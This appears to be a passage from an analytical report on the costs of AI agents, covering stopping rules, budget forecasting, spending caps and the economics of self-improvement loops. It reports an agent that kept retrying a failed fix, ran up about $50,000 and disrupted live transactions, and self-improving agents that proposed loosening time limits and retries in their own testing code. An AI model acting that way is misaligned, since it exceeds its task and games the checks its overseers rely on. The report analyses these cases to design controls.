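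In practice, outside agents have not fully regained their old access. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in the Pi coding agent that Anthropic would bill Pi's usage per token and not count it towards the user's plan. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers to offer a Claude login in their own products or to send users' requests through subscription accounts without permission; they must use per-token access. Subscribers may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, including one hosted by another company, but the plan limits are set for "ordinary, individual usage".

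Since October, the larger plans have also included credit for per-token use. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 or $200 a month for the two Max plans and $20 or $100 per seat for teams, up to $500 per team. Unused credit expires each month. How much use the credit covers depends on the settings described above. On Claude Opus 5.5, a month of half-hourly heartbeats with 120,000 tokens of context costs about $35 if every call reads from a warm one-hour cache, and $864 if every call has to write to the five-minute cache.

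## Budgets, stopping rules and loops that run away

Making calls cheaper and less frequent lowers an agent's costs, but it doesn't cap the total number of calls. The operator also needs a rule for when the agent should stop, and a budget in case the rule fails.

### The value of one more step

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of reasoning as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. In the version given by *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation c, given what the agent currently believes, is

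VOC(c) = (expected quality of the decision after c and the best later computations) − (quality of the decision now) − (expected cost of those computations).

The agent performs the computation with the highest value. When none has a positive value, it stops and acts on its best current answer.

Suppose a correct bug fix is worth $10 and a wrong one is worth nothing. The agent has a fix with a 70% chance of being right, so submitting it now has an expected value of $7.00. Another round of testing and repair costs 50 cents and would raise the chance to 80%. That adds $1.00 of expected value, so the agent should continue. If a further round would raise the chance only from 80% to 84%, it would add 40 cents of expected value but still cost 50 cents, so the agent should submit. The money it has already spent makes no difference to either decision.

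The formula includes later computations because some steps are useless on their own. Suppose that in the first round the agent spends 20 cents writing a test, then 30 cents running it and repairing the fix. Writing the test doesn't improve the fix, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would value that step at −20 cents, submit at once and miss a net gain of 50 cents. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that looking one step ahead is nevertheless a common shortcut, because the exact value is usually too hard to compute.

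A simpler rule is to stop once the agent's confidence reaches a fixed level, such as 90%. *OS-Pruner* (2026) shows that this rule can fall short of the best policy by an arbitrarily large amount, even with the best possible threshold. An agent that is 60% confident should stop if it has no way to learn more, while one that is 90% confident should continue if a ten-cent test could bring it to 99%, because the test adds 90 cents of expected value.

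Some recent systems instead weigh token use against the expected benefit. *STARE* (2026), a stopping method for agents that answer questions about long videos, treats one percentage point of accuracy as worth 10% of the tokens in an average run. Doubling the length of an average run is therefore worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by at least ten points. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses similar reasoning to decide when a model should abandon a problem. The model gives up when its estimated chance of eventual success falls below a set value. For example, if finishing the bug fix would cost another $2, the agent should give up when that chance is below 20%.

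All these rules need an estimate of what further work would achieve, and agents are bad at producing one. The gain depends on what the agent will do next. *STARE* has no formula for that, so it learns the comparison from recorded runs. An agent that has misunderstood a bug will probably also misjudge how close it is to a fix. Even when models know the benefit, they may not weigh it properly. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models dividing a token budget between questions respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth.

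Estimating the value of a step also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a good reasoner may do worse with perfect estimates than with none, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution. A practical rule therefore has to be roughly right while using little computation.

### Can an agent tell that it is failing?

The first section described how badly models forecast a task's cost before starting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether their forecasts improve during the work. They used five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments:

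- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, with a limit of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, questions that need several searches, with a limit of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench bug reports, with a limit of 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulation in which the agent manages stock for 24 weeks under limits on money, time and storage space.

The researchers recorded each agent working without a budget. They then replayed the recording up to each turn, added a summary of what the agent had used so far, and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. Replay is safer here than in tests of switching models because the question is asked outside the run and can't change what the agent did next.

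In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the ranges were too low more often than too high. Gemini's and Qwen's ranges were the most optimistic, and those of the two Claude models were the least. Gemini's ranges on Warehouse contained the true figure most often, but only 50.2% of the time. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 did best, at 44.3%.

In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last 20% of the run.

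Lin and colleagues conclude that task ability and budgeting ability are largely separate, and report a correlation of about 0.35. The paper is inconsistent about which two measures it correlated, and it refers to 20 combinations although those from Warehouse have no success rate. In the published results for the other 15, success correlates at about 0.45 with each of two measures, the accuracy of the ranges and the prediction of feasibility. With 15 points, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.8. The best model at a task is often not the best forecaster, but the evidence for two separate abilities is weak.

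The warnings can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the scaffold had ended each run at the first answer of "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
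| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If 100 tasks cost $3 each and 30 fail, early stopping would save $25 to $58 of the $90 spent on failures. If the largest saving comes with the largest loss of successes, as the false alarms suggest, the rule saves about $14 to $16 for each success lost. It is a poor choice when a finished task is worth much more than that, unless a person is asked before the run ends.

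These savings seem too large for warnings that come so late. GPT-5.2's warnings stopped 58% of its failed runs but saved 64% of the tokens, which is possible only if the stopped runs were longer than average and were stopped early. Savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero on Search-R1, so the early warnings probably came mostly in long runs. Failures on Warehouse are also unusual, because the researchers set half of the targets out of reach and the agent always worked for 12 turns whether or not it could meet its target.

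Long runs also give false alarms more chances. At Opus 4.7's rate of 2.2% per check, false alarms would end about two thirds of successful runs within 50 turns if they were independent. The small measured losses suggest that false alarms cluster in a few runs, though many of the test runs were also short. In a long run, it would be safer to require several warnings in a row before stopping.

The token savings don't include the cost of asking. In the 50-turn run from the first section, a separate call after every turn that rereads the context and writes 100 tokens would add about $1.38 to a bill of $3.22, or 43%. If 30% of runs fail and cost the same as the others, early stopping saves only 8–19% of total spending. Including the question in the agent's ordinary turns would add about 9% to the bill, or about 1% if it were included only every tenth turn. But an agent that has to keep judging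 its own progress might act differently, which the replays couldn't test.

Training helps more with recognising failure than with estimating cost. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The examples alone raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Its cost ranges contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both stages. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model either called everything impossible or answered in an invalid format.

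The 90% may not reflect much skill. Even the much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of the Sokoban puzzles, so if the test runs came from a similarly weak player, a model could score over 90% by always answering "impossible". The abstract also presents 47% as a general ceiling, although the same method reached 56.7% on Search-R1 and 78.5% on Warehouse costs. Models trained on one task kept only 17–36% of their score on another, so an operator would probably need to train on recordings of the agent's own kind of work.

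### Showing an agent its remaining budget

Agents can also stop too early. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-research agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that need persistent searching, an ordinary agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 searches before it gave up or settled on an answer, leaving most of its budget unused.

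Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker adds a few lines after every tool result, showing how many calls to each tool the agent has used and how many remain. It raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine comparisons across three models and three sets of questions. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp.

| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
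|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

The paper emphasises that the agent with the tracker matched the ordinary agent's accuracy with a tenth of the call limit and cost 31.3% less. But when both had a limit of ten calls, the tracker raised the cost by 31%. The agent with the tracker used more of its allowance and got more answers right, at about 64 cents for each extra correct answer. The ordinary agent with the low limit cost slightly less per correct answer than any other version.

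Some of the improvement may come from the tracker's instructions as well as its numbers. The tracker gives the agent guidelines for using tools at different budget levels and tells it to "make the best use of the available resources". To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues would need to test a version with the instructions but without the counts.

BATS is a fuller system built around the same idea. The agent keeps a tree-structured plan and checks any answer it finds against each condition in the question. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, it accepts the answer, continues with the same approach or tries another. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent.

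When BATS stopped at its first verified answer, its accuracy was 18.7%, so about half of the improvement came from continuing to look for other answers until the budget ran out. Using the whole budget suits hard questions where a correct answer is valuable, but it would be expensive for routine work.

### Two bills that grew unnoticed

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a weekend of coding by Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio. Jenkins was directing an agent from a phone and paying from a prepaid token wallet that charged another $1,000 to a card whenever it ran out. Jenkins noticed the spending only when opening a usage dashboard at dinner.

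A prepaid balance normally caps spending because calls fail once the money is gone, but automatic refills remove that cap. Maxio's staff had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit. Jenkins kept giving the agent instructions, so it wasn't looping by itself. Jenkins blamed the choice of model, the agent's mistakes and conversations that drifted towards things nobody wanted. A limit of one refill per weekend would have made Jenkins decide whether to continue.

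An agent without such supervision ran up a much larger bill. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts, with permission to read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying new corrections instead of stopping. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, incurred about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

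That works out to more than four calls a second at about $3.33 each. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, $3.33 buys over 400,000 fresh input tokens. An agent that waits for each response before making the next call could hardly make four calls a second with prompts that long. Either many calls ran in parallel, or much of the money went on other cloud services. If the money went on other services, a limit on model tokens would have left most of the bill uncapped.

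Churchill, whose company runs agents, argues that the scaffold should have checked a hard limit before every paid action, and that the task should end when the agent can't resolve a tool failure. Churchill also criticises the agent's permission to change live records. An agent that could only propose corrections might still have run up the bill, but it couldn't have disrupted transactions.

Runaway bills make up a small share of the incidents in public counts. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world damage. It gives two figures for financial harm, 19 in the text and 10 in the chart, and this category also includes trading losses. It also gives two figures for deleted data and code, 65 and 69. Overspending is probably underreported, since a company can pay the bill without telling anyone.

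### What each control can stop

| Control | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Nothing until someone responds | Fast spending, or spending at night |
| Cap on turns | Long loops | A few very expensive turns |
| Cap on tokens | Long loops and oversized contexts | Fees for other services |
| Cap on money | Any spending it counts | Charges that arrive late or through another account |
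| Cap on calls per minute | Fast loops | Slow loops that run for days |
| Detection of repeated actions | An agent that keeps doing the same thing | Loops in which every attempt differs |
| Human approval | Any action that requires it | Requests that people approve without reading |

In the accounting case, a cap of 200 calls would have ended the loop after about 48 seconds and $667. If someone had answered an alert and stopped the loop after 15 minutes, the agent would have spent about $12,500. That would still have avoided three quarters of the bill, although Churchill dismisses alerts as a control. How useful alerts are depends on how quickly the billing system updates and whether anyone is on duty.

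Turn caps are easy to set but only loosely related to cost. On GPT-6.2 Astra, opening a 125,000-token research paper on turn 10 roughly doubles the cost of the 50-turn run, to $6.42, without adding a turn. Token caps work better in that case, but they count all tokens equally. On the same model, three million tokens cost $1.20 if all are cached input and $120 if all are output. A dollar cap avoids both problems if it also covers tools and cloud services.

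A scaffold has to enforce a spending cap before each call, because the provider reports the cost only afterwards. It can calculate a call's maximum cost from the length of the context and the maximum length of the output. On GPT-6.2 Astra, a call that writes 100,000 tokens to the cache and may produce 10,000 tokens of output can cost up to $1.40. If ten agents check a shared balance at the same moment, each may find enough money for its own call, and together they can overspend by the cost of nine calls. The scaffold can prevent this by subtracting the maximum cost from the balance before each call and returning the unused part afterwards.

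Repetition is a more specific warning sign than spending, and a scaffold can detect it without calling a model. The scaffold should compare results as well as actions, because rerunning the same tests after each edit is normal, but running them five times without an edit suggests a loop. This check might not have caught the accounting agent, whose attempted corrections may all have been different. Counting consecutive failures of the formatting tool would have been a better test.

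Human approval can prevent damage that budgets don't prevent, such as a wrong payment. But it takes time, and the prompt cache can expire during a long wait. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and needs two minutes per request, each approval costs $2, so it makes little sense to require one for every dollar spent. It is reasonable to require approval for irreversible actions and for spending above what a task normally costs.

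### When a cap wastes a nearly finished task

Caps can increase the cost per solved task. Suppose a task has a median cost of $3, its cost varies between runs by the factor of 1.34 that Smékal found, and every run would succeed with a large enough budget. The table shows how different caps would affect 100 runs, assuming that costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Cap per run | Total spending | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
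|---|---|---|---|
| None | $313 | 100 | $3.13 |
| $6 | $313 | 99 | $3.15 |
| $4 | $302 | 84 | $3.60 |
| $3 | $271 | 50 | $5.41 |

The $4 cap saves $11 but loses 16 tasks. The runs it stops would have needed another 71 cents on average to finish, while restarting one costs $3.13. The $6 cap loses one task and still prevents a stuck run from costing $90, the amount Bai and colleagues' thirtyfold difference would imply here.

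A cap of about twice the median cost works well when an agent repeats the same kind of task. Costs vary far more between different kinds of task, so a single cap for all of them will mostly stop the hard ones. The operator can instead set caps by type of task, or pause a run at its limit and decide whether to extend it.

The decision to extend a run depends again on the value of computation. The $4 already spent can't be recovered, so extending the run makes sense only if the chance of finishing is worth the next dollar. If one run in 100 is permanently stuck and the rest behave as in the table, about one in 17 of the runs that reach $4 is stuck. Most runs that reach $4 are therefore worth another dollar, and a second limit at $6 will stop the stuck ones.

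Pausing works only if the scaffold keeps the agent's files and history. If the cache expires before the 50-turn agent resumes, writing its 108,000 tokens of context to the cache again costs $1.08 on GPT-6.2 Astra, about a third of the price of a new run. If the run can't be extended, a warning some turns before the limit gives the agent time to save its work and describe what remains. Budget Tracker's running count could serve as that warning.

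### Company budgets

Companies had the same problem on a larger scale in 2026. Lichtenberg relays reports that Uber used up its AI coding budget for the year within four months, a rate that would bring spending to three times the budget over 12 months. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. In a survey by WitnessAI, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said this happened "mostly or always". WitnessAI has an interest in that result because it sells software for controlling companies' use of AI. Projects can also go over budget because a company underestimated what a new technology would cost.

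An annual budget doesn't stop any calls unless someone connects it to the accounts that make them, and it is slow to reveal overspending. If Uber's spending was steady, the company had used 25% of its budget after one month instead of the planned 8%, so a monthly limit would have forced a decision in January. Spending probably grew, in which case the limit would have taken effect somewhat later.

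Maxio uses the usual controls, which limit each employee's spending and require approval for anything above the limit. Individual limits can still allow much more total spending than a company expects. If 500 developers can each spend $500 a month but typically spend $100, expected spending is $600,000 a year and the limits allow $3 million. Companies therefore also need a cap on total spending. They can't rely on that cap alone, because one runaway agent can use up the money and stop everyone else's work.

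After the $1,000 weekend, Jenkins also began sending simple work to cheaper models and using add-ons that shorten the model's replies. Jenkins estimated that one of these, "Caveman mode", cuts token use by 70%. If the model in the 50-turn run wrote 70% less on every turn, the run would cost only 32% less, including the saving from rereading less text. The real saving is probably lower, because much of what a coding agent writes is code and tool requests, which it can't abbreviate in the same way.

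Maxio has an internal leaderboard of AI spending, with Jenkins near the top. Such a ranking helps a company find unusual bills, but staff may read it as a measure of productivity. Dividing each person's spending by the amount of their work the company kept would make the ranking more useful, though someone would have to judge the work.

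## What self-improvement costs and when it pays

The budgets above limit work that someone has requested. Some agents also spend money on getting better at future work, through a self-improvement loop in which the agent proposes changes to itself, tests them and keeps some. It can always find another change to try. Only later tasks can earn the money back, so a loop can lose money even when the agent improves.

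### What an agent can change

| Part | Typical change | Cost of the change | Effect on later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes on what worked and what failed | A few model calls | The agent reads the notes on every later call |
| Instructions and skills | A revised prompt, or a file explaining how to do something | A few calls, plus tests | Longer prompts, but possibly fewer mistakes |
| Scaffold code | A new tool or a different order of steps | A programming task, plus tests | More or fewer calls per task |
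| Model weights | Further training on examples | Collecting examples, GPU time and tests | No extra text, but a separate model to host |

Belcak and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a small model takes little compute, but the operator has to repeat it after moving to a new base model. The loops below change the other three parts and not the weights.

### The cost of one round

In each round, a model studies records of past work and proposes a change, and the agent builds the changed version. The scaffold then tests that version on a set of tasks and keeps or discards it. If proposing and building cost P, testing costs T and the loop runs for R rounds, the total is

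R × (P + T).

Testing usually accounts for most of the cost of self-improvement. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) found that a coding agent spent 12 cents proposing and building a change, and $6.00 testing it on 50 programming exercises. Thirty such rounds would cost about $184. Changes that don't help cost just as much to test, so if one in ten helps, each improvement costs about $61.

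### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known loop of this kind, the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025), is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

The experiment started with a simple coding agent that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round picked an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a failed task and suggested one general improvement, which the agent then made to its own code. The archive kept every new agent that could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent, because a weak version sometimes led to a strong one later.

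To save money, the researchers tested in stages. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more. If it then solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive, it attempted another 140.

The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The loop added tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and a routine that attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. The researchers also ran simplified versions of the loop.

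| Version | Best agent | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | About $22,000 |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | About $10,000 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | About $10,000 |

The full system cost more partly because more of its new agents worked. About 51% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the simplified versions, so about 15 more agents went on to the longer tests. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the extra agents accounts for over a third of the $12,000 difference. Testing all 41 working agents on 60 tasks would cost about $14,400, or two thirds of the full system's bill, not counting the 200-task tests.

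The better agents also cost more to run, as expected when one of the improvements is to attempt each task several times. Zhang, Hu and colleagues don't say how much more these agents cost, and they add that some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

### Why $300 and $15 are hard to compare

Other loops have cost far less. *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports costs of about $300 for Meta Agent Search and about $15 for Gödel Agent. In Meta Agent Search, a fixed "meta agent" writes new agent designs in code and tests them. Gödel Agent rewrites its own code. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on a set of school maths problems and Meta Agent Search scored 53.4%. On three other sets of questions, their scores differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

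Each total depends on the number of rounds, the size of the tests and the price of the models, so the twentyfold difference doesn't show that Gödel Agent's method is 20 times as efficient. The rounds also differ, since Meta Agent Search produces a whole new agent in each one while Gödel Agent may change only part of itself.

Neither total is comparable with $22,000, because these tests consist of short questions, while each SWE-bench task cost the Darwin Gödel Machine nearly $6. The system also ran on Polyglot, a set of shorter programming exercises in several languages. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5, so 80 rounds of tests would have cost at most $400.

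A fixed procedure written by people can sometimes match these searches. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, scored 36.4% on a set of graduate science questions, compared with 34.9% for Gödel Agent and 34.6% for Meta Agent Search. Hou and colleagues' own method, MARS, uses a single round in which a model groups past mistakes by type and writes advice for each group. It beat Gödel Agent on the other three sets of questions when combined with a majority vote over five sampled answers. That combination saves money on the search but requires paying for five answers to every later question.

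### Cheaper searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the agent, but not the procedure that looked for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in March 2026) made that procedure editable as well. This brought no clear advantage on Polyglot, where the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the old one's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The advantage appeared when the researchers moved agents to a new kind of work. The agents had spent up to 100 rounds learning to predict whether conferences would accept papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. They then had 50 rounds to improve a program that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. Their graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, compared with zero for graders produced by an agent without the earlier experience. Some of that gain came from learning to answer in the required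 format. The experienced agents had also built themselves a performance log and a memory of earlier attempts.

An inexperienced agent that could revise its own procedure reached 61% after 200 rounds. The earlier experience may therefore have saved up to 150 rounds, although the inexperienced agent could have come close to 61% well before round 200. Experienced agents given 200 rounds reached 64%, which was not significantly better.

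A hundred rounds used about 83.6 million tokens, 33 million of them for making changes. Testing used the rest, about 60%, which is a smaller share than in the coding loops. If all the tokens were fresh input, they would cost $167 at the November price of GPT-6.2 Sol. That cost doesn't include the computing power needed to train the simulated robots.

Another way to save money is to predict which changes are worth testing. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, October 2026) describes a method that first tests 96 trial edits to a coding agent, then fits a simple formula to the results. The formula predicts an edit's success from the parent agent's success rate and eight numbers summarising the edit's text. In each of 24 later steps, the model proposes eight edits, and the scaffold tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

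Darzi and colleagues compared this with the selection rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses a parent based on the results of that agent and its descendants, and tests every new agent. Both methods got the same number of test runs. The table shows success on tasks that neither method used during its search.

| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel rule | Edits scored first |
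|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The scoring method did better each time, but only slightly. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. The formula's predictions correlated weakly with the measured results (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34).

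The method didn't reduce testing in this experiment, because 66–72% of the test runs were used to label the 96 trial edits. If a later search on HumanEval+ could reuse the formula, it would need about 1,200 test runs instead of 8,496. But the researchers fitted a new formula for every search, so they didn't test whether an old one still works after the agent has changed.

Fu and colleagues used a language model as a judge that reads the code of two agents and picks the better one, at about 4 cents per comparison. Their search ranks each new agent using up to ten comparisons, then uses the ranking to choose which agents to develop further and which to test first. With o3-mini on Polyglot, the search raised the success rate from 14.2% to 35.1%. The paper gives the cost of this run as $150 in one place and $86.80 in another. Without the judge, the search reached 29.8%. The size of the judge's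 benefit is uncertain because that result comes from a single run, and three repeats with the judge ranged from 32.0% to 35.6%.

### The break-even number of tasks

Suppose a loop costs C and raises the agent's success rate by g. Each solved task is worth v, and the improved agent costs x more to run per task. The loop pays for itself after

N = C / (gv − x) tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cost $22,000 and raised success by 30 percentage points. If a solved task is worth $10 and the new agent costs $1 more per task, the net gain is 0.30 × $10 − $1 = $2 per task, and the loop breaks even after 11,000 tasks. The $1 is an assumption and stays fixed in the table, while the value of a solved task varies.

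| Value of a solved task | Net gain per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | −$0.10 | Never breaks even |
| $5 | $0.50 | 44,000 |
| $10 | $2.00 | 11,000 |
| $50 | $14.00 | 1,571 |

The formula also applies only if the operator would otherwise keep running the old agent. At the experiment's prices, an attempt cost about $5.83, and the old agent solved one task in five. If a solved task were worth $10, the operator would lose $3.83 per attempt with the old agent and $1.83 with the improved one, so running neither would be best.

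If each solved task were worth $20, the old agent would still lose money, but the new one would earn $3.17 per attempt. Without the new agent, the best choice would be to run no agent at all, so the self-improvement loop would break even after about 6,900 tasks instead of the 4,400 the formula gives.

Cheaper self-improvement loops recover their cost over far fewer tasks. Fu and colleagues' search gained 20.9 percentage points on Polyglot for at most $150. If solving one of these small exercises is worth $1 and the agent's running cost stays the same, the search pays for itself within about 720 attempted exercises.

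### Would another model have given the same gain?

Changing the model in a scaffold takes little work, so an operator should compare that option with a self-improvement loop before running the loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested their original and improved scaffolds with other models, and their results allow this comparison. The first row for each benchmark shows the model used to test agents during the search.

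| Benchmark and model | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the original scaffold, but gained 40 points from the improved scaffold. The original's crude tools probably limited both models. On Polyglot, switching from o3-mini to either Claude model gave a higher score than 80 rounds of self-improvement. With the Claude models, the improved scaffold added only 1.2 to 1.3 points, or about three of the 225 exercises. The Claude models may cost more per exercise, which would count against switching.

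Fu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their search raised o3-mini's score on Polyglot to 35.1%, while GPT-5 mini scored 34.7%, apparently in the original scaffold. The improved scaffold also raised GPT-5 mini's score, so an operator could have gained from both switching models and improving the scaffold.

A better scaffold may also be available for free. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues wrote their paper, the open-source agent OpenHands solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. An operator could have downloaded it instead of spending $22,000 to reach 50%. The experiment was still worthwhile as research because it showed that a self-improvement loop could reach that level without human design work.

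New models also limit how long an improvement stays valuable. The best small model in Zhou and colleagues' tests solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold that nobody had evolved for it. If an operator expects to replace the agent in six months, the agent must handle about 60 tasks a day to reach the 11,000 needed to break even.

### Why continuous loops get more expensive

A self-improvement loop that never stops usually collects more memory, which the agent has to read on later tasks. According to Hou and colleagues, growing memory was the main source of Gödel Agent's costs. On GPT-6.2 Astra, adding a 2,048-token note to the 50-turn run from the first section costs about 6 cents. The last turn of that run costs about 8 cents, so the note pays for itself if it saves one turn. A 100,000-token memory adds $2.96, nearly doubling the run's $3.22 cost.

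Later gains also tend to be smaller. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the version in which the original agent made every change gained 19 points for about $10,000. The full system gained another 11 points for an extra $12,000. If each solved task is worth $10 and running costs stay the same, the first 19 points would pay for themselves after about 5,300 tasks and the other 11 after about 10,900. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system, including its human researchers, and uses the term "frontier hardness" for the same effect, in which improvement work becomes less productive as capability rises.

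Smaller gains need much larger tests. If two agents each succeed about half the time and attempt separate sets of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.5/n). For a gain of d to equal two standard errors, each agent needs

n = 2/d² tasks.

Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of tests. The costs below use $5.83 per SWE-bench task and 12 cents per Polyglot exercise.

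| Gain | Tasks per agent | SWE-bench cost | Polyglot cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | $1,170 | $24 |
| 5 points | 800 | $4,670 | $96 |
| 2 points | 5,000 | $29,200 | $600 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | $117,000 | $2,400 |

Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. But the cost still rises with the square of the precision.

If the test set is too small, a long search will select agents that scored well by luck. Fu and colleagues ran a search on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested selected agents three times on all 89 tasks. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 (28%) and averaged 29.2% on the full set. The agent with the highest score during the search solved 19 of the 50 (38%) but averaged 28.1% on the full set.

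Chance alone can produce such a result. If 20 agents each had a 29.2% chance of solving each task, the best of them would solve about 21 of 50 on average. If some tasks were consistently harder than others, the range of scores would be somewhat narrower, but a best score of 19 would still be unremarkable.

The judge's pick solved only 18 of the 50 but averaged 36.7% on the full set. The judge had found in the code that the top scorer's main addition, a routine for checking its own work, was switched off by default. This is a good reason to read the code as well as count successes, although it comes from one search.

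A self-improvement loop can also learn to exploit its tests. Fu and colleagues saw proposals to extend time limits and allow more retries in the testing code, and blocked such changes by restricting which files the agent could edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the o1 model had access to the hidden tests for the failed tasks it analysed, so answers could have leaked into the agent's code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of leakage, and their scaffold also did better on a benchmark it had not been developed on.

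*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses two precautions. Each agent works towards a public score, but the search selects agents by a separate private score. Every agent also gets the same budget per task, so it can't raise its score just by using more compute. Without equal budgets, an operator may pay for a long search and get an agent that scores higher only because it tries everything three times.

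### The case for background work

An agent can also use idle time to prepare for particular requests. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues had models study a text before any question about it arrived and write down conclusions that might be useful. On maths problems adapted for the test, the models then needed about a fifth as much compute at question time to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared a text, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. That figure assumes that a token produced while the user waits costs ten times as much as one produced in the background, and the saving would be smaller if both cost the same.

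Like a cache write, preparation recovers its upfront cost through later savings. If it costs 4 units and lowers the cost of each answer from 1 unit to 0.2, it breaks even at the fifth question. The method worked best when the questions were easy to predict from the text. An agent could prepare a busy code repository overnight, perhaps during a heartbeat, but would waste money preparing every document that someone might open.

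Shorter waits can matter more than lower token use. Sun and colleagues value a person's time at $33.54 an hour. At that rate, saving someone a minute is worth 56 cents, which would pay for 280,000 fresh input tokens on GPT-6.2 Sol.

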